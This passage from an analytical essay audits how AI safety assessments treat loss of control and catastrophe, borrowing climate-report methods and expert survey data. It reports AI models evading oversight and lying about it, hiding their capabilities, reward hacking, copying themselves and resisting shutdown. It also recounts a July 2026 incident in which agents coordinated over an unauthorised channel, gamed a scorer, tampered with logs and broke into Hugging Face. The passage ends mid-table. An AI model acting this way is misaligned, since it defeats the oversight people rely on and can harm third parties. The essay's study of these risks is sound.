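| Does it appear in the summary? | The summary names it | Only a chapter names it |
| How likely is it? | A range or bound, or the reason nobody can give one | "Cannot be ruled out" |
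| How could it happen? | The main steps and the conditions for them | A name with no explanation |
| How bad would it be? | The size, place, timing and people affected | "Severe impacts" |
| What is the evidence? | The kinds of evidence, their faults and a confidence level | A confidence level alone |
| What should people watch? | A measurable sign, and the level that would change the assessment | "More research is needed" |
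| Does its share of the text fit its share of expected harm? | A large gap has a stated reason | Nobody has compared them |

The outline for AR7's new chapter lists drivers, evidence and its limits, the size of the consequences and early-warning indicators as topics to cover. It doesn't list likelihood, so the authors will have to add that on their own initiative.

For the last question, the auditor should count the sentences about the outcome separately in the summary and the chapters, and have a second person classify a sample as a check. Counting sentences also works for subjects without a temperature scale, such as AI. Estimating expected harm requires assumptions, which the auditor should state and vary. The table below does this for the 2021 count at 700 ppm, assuming average warming of 2°C, 4°C and 7°C in the three groups, and harm that rises with either the square or the fourth power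 of warming.

| Warming | Share of mentions | Share of probability | Share of harm (square) | Share of harm (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3°C | almost 90% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 3–6°C | about 10% | 57% | 59% | 37% |
| 6°C or more | below 1% | 10% | 32% | 61% |

The worst outcomes account for a smaller share of expected harm when emissions are lower. Suppose there is a 3% chance of exceeding 4°C, with average warming of 4.5°C if that happens and 2.7°C otherwise. Warming above 4°C then accounts for about 8% of expected harm if harm rises with the square of warming, and 19% if it rises with the fourth power.

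An outcome's share of the text doesn't have to match its share of the expected harm. A well-understood danger may need only a page, and a panel can't write at length when there is little research to summarise. But if an outcome accounts for somewhere between 8% and 19% of the expected harm and gets one sentence in a thousand, the panel should be able to explain why. If the chapters cover the outcome at length and the summary omits it, the auditor should look at how the panel drafted and approved the summary. If the chapters barely cover it either, the auditor should look next at the research literature.

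## What AI assessments say about catastrophe and loss of control

AI assessments don't describe outcomes in temperatures that a reader could count, so learning how they treat the worst outcomes requires reading the relevant passages. The International AI Safety Report has the most detailed account, covering AI systems that nobody can control, biological and chemical weapons made with AI's help, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. A United Nations panel, an international research agenda from Singapore and a study for the American government discuss some of the same risks.

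### Changing definitions of loss of control

The AI Safety Report has covered loss of control since its interim version of May 2024. That version described scenarios in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once it was clear that they were causing harm. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.) It reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

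The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and nearly 300 pages, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of its mostly technical approach. The edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its key findings listed loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was gradually emerging. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected harm to whole societies within a few years.

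Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two shorter Key Updates, that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. This October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. A second update in November, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. According to its foreword, it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

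The February 2026 edition has two slightly different definitions of loss of control. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues keep the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". In the section on loss of control, they require only that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If a government could regain control only by shutting down most of its country's data centres, the outcome would meet the second definition but not the first, because there would be a clear path to regaining control.

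That section covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. In the "passive" version, people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer have real control, even though no system has resisted them. The 2026 edition partly discusses the passive version in a section on human autonomy.

### The conditions for losing control

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The chance of losing control by some date is then

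chance of loss of control = c × h × d

Here c is the chance that systems become capable enough, h is the chance that such systems would use their capabilities to undermine control, and d is the chance that they then get the opportunity. The report traces the disagreement among experts to these three questions, though it contains no such calculation. Suppose one expert puts the chances at 80%, 50% and 50%, and another puts them at 40%, 10% and 25% (invented figures). Multiplying them gives 20% for the first expert and 1% for the second. Their results differ by a factor of 20, although their estimates differ only by a factor of two on capabilities, five on propensity and two on deployment.

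Most of the evidence in the 2026 edition concerns capabilities, and most of it comes from laboratory tests.

| Capability | What researchers observed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Evading oversight | Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it | The researchers set up the situation |
| Recognising a test | OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning that mentioned the possibility of being in a test | Research on the causes is at an early stage |
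| Hiding capabilities | Some models scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions | Seen in some experimental settings |
| Working alone for long periods | Agents completed software tasks that take experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time | They lost track of progress on longer tasks |
| Copying itself | A model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |

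A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so anyone who has them can run a copy on suitable computers. A system that could make copies of itself and pay for the computers to run them would be hard to shut down.

In these tests, models usually failed in basic ways or researchers detected the behaviour. For humans to lose control, a system would have to combine several of the capabilities reliably over a long period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk, although they are improving in relevant areas. "Current" refers to the systems of 2025, as the edition draws on evidence published before December of that year.

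A capable system might undermine control because someone instructed it to, or because it was "misaligned", meaning it tended to behave in ways its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training had rewarded both getting the coin and going to that location, and the agent had learned the unintended goal.

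Training can also reward a model for finding a loophole in a test, which is called reward hacking. Evaluators have developed methods that reduce this behaviour but do not eliminate it, and penalising it can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring. This makes good results harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the test may no longer detect the problem.

According to the report, the danger also depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources the system can access, and which actions it is allowed to take. A system that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Companies may feel commercial pressure to grant more access than is safe, because restrictions can be expensive and slow to develop.

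### Likelihood without a probability scale

The 2026 edition gives no probability for loss of control. It states that expert opinion "varies greatly", with some experts considering the scenarios implausible and others thinking them likely enough, given their severity, to merit attention. Some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, which would fit AR6's category of outcomes whose probability is "not well known".

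The AI report has no equivalent of the IPCC's likelihood scale. For example, a table on cyber threats describes AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, without a numerical range for either term. A reader used to the IPCC's scale would take these to mean at least 90% and at least 66%, but nothing in the table supports that reading. The table also covers the causes of past trends, not the chance of a future disaster.

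The panel describes how experts disagree, what evidence exists and what evidence is missing. For loss of control, the missing pieces include detailed accounts of how it might happen and an agreed level of capability at which safeguards should become mandatory. The chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response. The panel can therefore cover a danger without first agreeing that it is probable, but readers have to judge from each section how seriously to take it.

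The probabilities that the report does give mostly concern AI progress. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. Such an acceleration would leave less time to develop safeguards, but neither figure is a probability of catastrophe.

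Even forecasts of progress can quickly become outdated. Experts in another study gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports a top FrontierMath score of 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast was evidently too cautious.

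### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 edition also includes four scenarios for AI progress from the OECD. It calls all four plausible and assigns no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need substantial human support | Larger models bring little benefit, or investment falls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
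| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants that can use a computer and remember relevant information | Existing methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms | The doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work and pursue broad strategic goals on their own | Breakthroughs, and AI that speeds up its own development | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

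The IPCC estimates the warming that would follow from each of its emissions scenarios, but the AI report does not estimate the chance or amount of harm in any of its own scenarios. Its section on loss of control refers back to the chapter with those scenarios when it discusses how AI that automates AI research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

The scenarios can still be partly linked to the conditions for loss of control. In the first scenario, AI systems cannot stay coherent over longer, complex tasks, so they would lack one of the capabilities that loss of control requires. In the last two, they could work with considerable autonomy for long periods. That would meet part of the first condition, but it would not show whether the systems were misaligned or what access people had given them. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had found that progress had not slowed and was potentially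 accelerating, which fits the last two scenarios better than the first two.

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more concrete. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Researchers have also used an AI model to design a working virus, although it infects only bacteria.

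An AI system's good answers to test questions do not prove that it could help a novice make a weapon. Researchers measure how much an AI system helps, which they call "uplift", by comparing people who have one with people who have only the internet. Most earlier studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help. Laws and treaties limit such research, so participants perform harmless substitute tasks. Bengio and colleagues also note that a would-be attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

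They conclude that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall risk. Their section describes the steps towards a weapon but does not estimate how many people an attack might kill. A planner would learn where safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could interrupt the process, but not how large an outbreak to prepare for.

The 2026 edition cites evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The edition reaches no conclusion on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, since both can use it to find software flaws. Its cyberattack section deals mainly with how AI changes attacks and does not describe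 a worst case, such as a long national power outage.

### Where the warnings appear

In the 2026 edition, loss of control has its own entry in the executive summary, under "malfunctions", and an eight-page section in the chapter on risks. The sections on biological and chemical risks and on cyberattacks are about seven pages each. The summary entry includes a definition of loss of control and the statement that current systems lack the capabilities it would require. The possibility of human extinction appears only in the longer section.

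A one-page list of "key developments" since the previous edition comes before the summary. It includes biological weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. It does include a related problem, which is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A reader of that page might not connect this problem with loss of control. The 2025 key findings did name loss of control, but they had a broader purpose than this list, which covers recent changes.

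### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report, which is preliminary, in July 2026. It plans to publish briefs on particular subjects, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the launch press release (United Nations, 2026).

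The panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its two main examples are novices using AI to cause harm in areas such as biotechnology and cyberattacks, and people failing to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It states that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down.

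The section on agents lists loss of control first and says the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act. Current oversight does not reliably detect models that hide their capabilities or pretend to share their developers' goals. The panel adds that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. If this speeds up AI progress, loss of control could become more likely, because systems that outsmart people would be harder to control.

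The United Nations panel is less specific than the AI Safety Report. Neither its executive summary nor its section on agents defines loss of control, mentions extinction or estimates a probability. The AI Safety Report states prominently that current systems lack the necessary capabilities and that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, but these passages include neither statement. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, so its comprehensive report may cover the one among experts. The phrase "grows significantly" gives no starting level, so it could describe a rise from 0.1% to 1% or from 10% to 30%.

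The panel had newer evidence on cyberattacks. Within weeks of testing, advanced AI models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. With their help, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel points out that attackers could use the same ability, and that developers have therefore restricted access to the most capable models.

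### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Their consensus is about which research matters most, so people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could still support it. For example, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may both want better tests.

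In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check whether the oversight works. They call for tests that remain reliable when a model can recognise them, and for ways to verify oversight by AI systems.

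The main report's chapter on risk assessment includes a short section on assessing the risk of loss of control, and a separate chapter covers control. An overview for policymakers also lists loss of control as a policy area. The executive summary does not give the likelihood of loss of control or describe how severe the consequences could be.

Casper and Mindermann use stronger wording about biological weapons than the AI Safety Report does. They write that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with relevant capabilities, and their overview includes "pandemic-scale threats" among the dangers to prevent. They want uplift studies to come with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A developer would then know before a study what result should stop a release.

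### RAND's assessment for the US government

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) responds to a requirement Congress set in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It defines a global catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. It treats human extinction separately, as an existential risk.

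The AI Safety Report defines loss of control by what happens to the AI system, so its definition covers different events from the Act's. A system that escaped control and badly damaged one country's banks could count as a loss of control without reaching the Act's threshold. Terrorists could also reach that threshold by creating a pandemic with an AI system that remained under their control. The evidence on AI and asteroids is also very different, since astronomers can count asteroids and study past impacts, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

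### How the descriptions of loss of control compare

The other three documents all discuss loss of control directly, but only the AI Safety Report fully defines it and describes a range of outcomes in the passages compared here.

| | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | None in the executive summary or the section on agents | None in the executive summary |
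| Likelihood | Expert views vary greatly, and current systems lack the capabilities | Grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act | No estimate in the executive summary, but early warnings exist |
| Severity | Varies, up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity | "Catastrophic outcomes" | Not described in the executive summary |
| Evidence | Mostly laboratory tests, with theory about future systems | Laboratory tests and cases of agents violating instructions | Problems that already affect safety testing |
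| Placement | Executive summary and an eight-page section, but not the key developments | Executive summary and the sections on agents and security | Executive summary, policy overview and a short section on assessing the risk |

The three documents also share authors. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the Singapore document's lead writers, worked on the AI Safety Report as a writer and an adviser respectively. The documents draw on much of the same research too. As with the tipping-point reports, their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

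## Judging the weight AI assessments give to catastrophe

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers loss of control more fully than the other AI assessments, so it is the best one to audit. The seven audit questions designed for climate reports apply to it almost unchanged.

### An audit of the February 2026 report

| Question | What the report provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
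| Does it appear in the summary? | A three-sentence entry on loss of control, which doesn't mention extinction | Mostly adequate |
| How likely is it? | No range or bound, but an explanation of why experts disagree | Partly adequate |
| How could it happen? | Three conditions and the factors behind each, but no example worked through from start to finish | Mostly adequate |
| How bad would it be? | Outcomes up to extinction, with no sizes, places or dates | Inadequate |
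| What is the evidence? | Laboratory tests and their limits, without a confidence level | Mostly adequate |
| What should people watch? | Several capabilities, but no level that would change the assessment | Partly adequate |
| Does its share of the text fit its share of expected harm? | Eight of the 52 pages on risks, with no comparison to the harm | Inadequate |

The section describes how people might lose control of AI and what researchers have seen in tests, which is more than AR6's summary offers on a collapse of the AMOC. It leaves gaps on how likely the harm is and how large it would be, and a government needs to know both before it can decide how much to spend.

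Under the audit, an assessment can omit a probability if it has a good reason. Bengio and colleagues have one, since they list uncertainty estimates among the missing evidence. But they could have reported how far apart the experts' estimates are. "Varies greatly" could describe a range from 1% to 5% or from 0.1% to 90%.

AI assessments report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. A government could track this figure, but without an agreed threshold it would not know when to act.

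The executive summary gives each of its eight risks between two and four sentences. Loss of control and labour-market impacts get three each. This avoids an argument about which risk matters most, but readers can't use the length of each description to judge how severe the risk is.

### What AI researchers said when asked

Surveys could have filled part of the gap on likelihood. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In its main question, the project asks for the probability, without specifying a time frame, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

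AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers answered the survey in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026. The 2023 figures below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

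| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the whole survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51%, across three versions |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. The median doubled between the surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Reporting that the perceived risk doubled would therefore exaggerate the change in opinion.

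Non-response is a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in 2024, and about 760 are known to have given at least 10%. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from about 4% to 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 95% of those who started reached the last page, which addresses a different objection, that people gave up halfway. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

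The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so at least one of the answers could be off by 56 years. Answers about extinction have varied less with wording. In 2023, AI Impacts tried four versions of that question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

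Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Portfolio mentions another study that partly supports this, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

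Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models and found that their 10% figure matched the median AI researcher's. It warns that the models are probably repeating published surveys, so their answers add no independent support.

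### The forecasting tournament and later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI as near 3%, which was the median among the AI specialists. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. Both groups made their estimates before ChatGPT's release.

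The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts about AI progress. In one survey, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to progress by 2030. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic pointed out the error. The panel disagreed widely even on a fairly concrete question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

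*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about smaller catastrophes. They rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if nothing changed. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be above

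1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The risks overlap, so the true total should be lower, but the result is still surprising. The threshold explains much of it. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A minister who reads that experts expect "catastrophe" could easily imagine something far worse.

A probability of extinction means little without the period it covers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and periods are as easy to confuse as outcomes. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly but says "this decade" in its opening summary, which shortens the period by several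 years. A constant risk of 10% a decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, whereas the tournament's 3% is equivalent to about 0.4% a decade. Hubinger may well think that most of the risk falls in the next few years, in which case his figure for 2100 would be much lower than 54%.

The next edition of the AI Safety Report could say, "Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster range from below 1% to above 50%. They come from unrepresentative samples and cover different outcomes and periods, so they do not support a single figure." This would be much more informative than "varies greatly", and the panel would not have to endorse any of the estimates.

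### Ranking the dangers at three probabilities

An expected-harm comparison shows when the disagreement matters. The low figure below is the superforecasters' 0.4%, the middle is the 5% median from the 2023 survey, and the high is the 2024 mean, rounded to 18%. The survey figures include disempowerment and have no deadline, so they are probably too high for extinction by 2100. The comparison is based on a world population of about 8.3 billion. The two other disasters are hypothetical. One is an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 5% of the population, and the other is certain to happen but barely reaches the expert study's threshold of a million deaths.

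| Disaster | Probability by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-death disaster | 100% | 1 million | 1 million |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 10% | 415 million | 42 million |
| Extinction, low figure | 0.4% | 8.3 billion | 33 million |
| Extinction, middle figure | 5% | 8.3 billion | 415 million |
| Extinction, high figure | 18% | 8.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

Extinction ranks below the pandemic at the low figure and far above it at the other two. The order changes at a probability of 0.5%. Both survey figures give the same ranking, so there is no need to choose between them to rank the dangers. Extinction would still come first at the middle figure if half of that probability were for disempowerment without any deaths. The million-death disaster comes last in every case, even though it is certain.

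Policies can rank differently. Suppose one programme would cut the probability of the pandemic by a fifth, and another that costs the same would cut the probability of extinction by only a hundredth, because nobody knows how to do better.

| Figure for extinction | Expected deaths prevented by the pandemic programme | Expected deaths prevented by the extinction programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.3 million | 0.3 million |
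| Middle | 8.3 million | 4.2 million |
| High | 8.3 million | 15 million |

The pandemic programme is now the better choice at the middle figure too. So a government that is confident about how the dangers rank may still not know where to spend its money. This is a good reason for an assessment to cover how well the remedies work.

The comparison can also help answer the audit's last question. Loss of control takes up about 53% of the pages that the February report gives to it and to biological and chemical risks combined. In the example, extinction accounts for 44% of the combined expected deaths from extinction and the pandemic at the low figure, and 91% at the middle one. The report's share for loss of control would be about right for someone who agrees with the superforecasters and too small for someone who agrees with the median researcher. This test is rough because loss of control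 need not end in extinction, and there may not be enough research on a danger to fill more pages.

Counting deaths also leaves out discrimination, lost privacy and most of the other harm that AI already does. Including these harms would reduce the relative weight of catastrophe, but including future generations would increase it, because even a tiny probability of extinction would then outweigh almost everything else.

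### Why catastrophe might deserve more weight

Unlike other disasters, extinction is permanent. The survivors of even a terrible pandemic could rebuild and take better precautions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Extinction is uniquely bad because it leaves no survivors, but that also makes it harder to bring about, so anyone who bases an argument on these stakes has to explain how the last people would die. Disempowerment could be just as permanent, and it doesn't require anyone to die.

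Waiting for proof may also be harmful. If a safeguard takes three years to agree on and build, and the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every seven months, agents that start with half-hour tasks will be doing 18-hour tasks by the time the safeguard is ready. A government that waits until agents are clearly dangerous would then spend three years without it. Outside the report, Bengio has similarly said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

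*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. That seems right for cheap precautions such as testing and incident reporting. The argument is less convincing for stopping AI development, because the benefits lost might be very large and nobody knows how much a pause would lower the risk. A panel that accepts the argument should still distinguish the probability that justifies investigating a danger from the probability that justifies an expensive response.

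### Why the probabilities might not deserve much weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from accepted physics, but there is no comparable record or theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events this rare. Someone with an excellent record on elections might be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of extinction.

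Some people who give high estimates partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that reducing uncertainty should be a major goal of policy and that governments should prepare for catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because these would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, one that spreads gradually like electricity.

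Kapoor worked on the February report as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report gives no probability for loss of control, which is consistent with their argument, although other contributors may have had different reasons for leaving one out.

Their argument is strong against using 10% as an input to a cost-benefit analysis, but weaker against using probabilities at all, because governments can't avoid judging how likely the danger is. A government that rejects a cheap safeguard is acting as if the probability were very low, even if it never writes down a number. The expected-harm example needed only a rough judgement about whether the chance of extinction was above 0.5%. Researchers might not agree on that either, but it is an easier question than whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

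AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premises. It predicts that advanced AI will spread quickly and rejects setting some risks apart as "speculative". The disagreement about policy therefore stems largely from one about speed. Society can adapt as problems appear if capable AI spreads over several decades, but resilience measures may come too late if it spreads in only a few years.

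Other critics want a more detailed account of how extinction would happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a deadly virus, because a single wrong step or temperature can ruin the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter system might trick people into doing the laboratory work.

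Larsen's reply deals with access to a laboratory, but Xing's point about how often such work fails still stands. Researchers could study the two separately, by testing how often AI systems persuade people to take harmful steps and by using uplift studies to measure how often novices complete the laboratory work. A detailed storyline would help sceptics too, because they could identify the step they consider impossible.

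The last objection is that attention to extinction crowds out attention to the harm AI already does. Scientific American's article names discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The February report supports this objection in one respect, because its writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They say that other bodies, including the United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. But the report still has about 24 pages on AI-generated crime, manipulation, jobs and human autonomy, three times as many as on loss of control. The survey results also give little reason to think that researchers must choose between the two concerns, since large shares worry about both. Still, governments have limited time and money, and a report that omits discrimination makes it easier for them to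 overlook it.

### Where the climate parallel fails

The IPCC's methods depend on knowledge that AI researchers don't have. Climate scientists disagree about how sensitive the climate is, but they agree on how carbon dioxide traps heat and can compare their models with a long record of past climates. AI researchers have no settled theory of how a trained system's goals will change as it becomes more capable, and today's kind of general-purpose AI is only a few years old. Their problem resembles predicting the collapse of West Antarctic ice cliffs more than estimating climate sensitivity, though even the ice-cliff modellers could test their rule for how ice breaks.

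The experts also disagree on whether the likelihood is low. On the IPCC's scale, 0.4% would be "exceptionally unlikely" and 10% "very unlikely". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks everyone's death is the most likely outcome of present AI development. Calling AI catastrophe a "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" would therefore take a side in this disagreement, so the WCRP's phrase "unknown-likelihood" suits it better.

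AI assessments also go out of date faster than climate assessments. Warming changes little between the end of an IPCC report's evidence period and its publication, but some of the February report's statements about agents already needed revision by the summer.

Some of the climate methods still work for AI. Just as the IPCC estimates warming for a given emissions scenario, an AI panel could estimate how often agents with a given ability would evade monitoring if a company let them rent computers, without predicting whether any company will. Because AI progresses quickly, forecasts about it often resolve within a year or two, so a panel could learn fairly soon which experts are overconfident about AI's abilities. That would not prove that the other experts can judge the chance of extinction.

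### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The most important evidence since February comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an investigation in August. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

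Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate closed environment, used a shared channel that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked for every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

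The incident bears on each of the three conditions for loss of control in the February report.

| Condition | What the incident shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents can coordinate for days and break into a real company | That they could survive a determined effort to shut them down |
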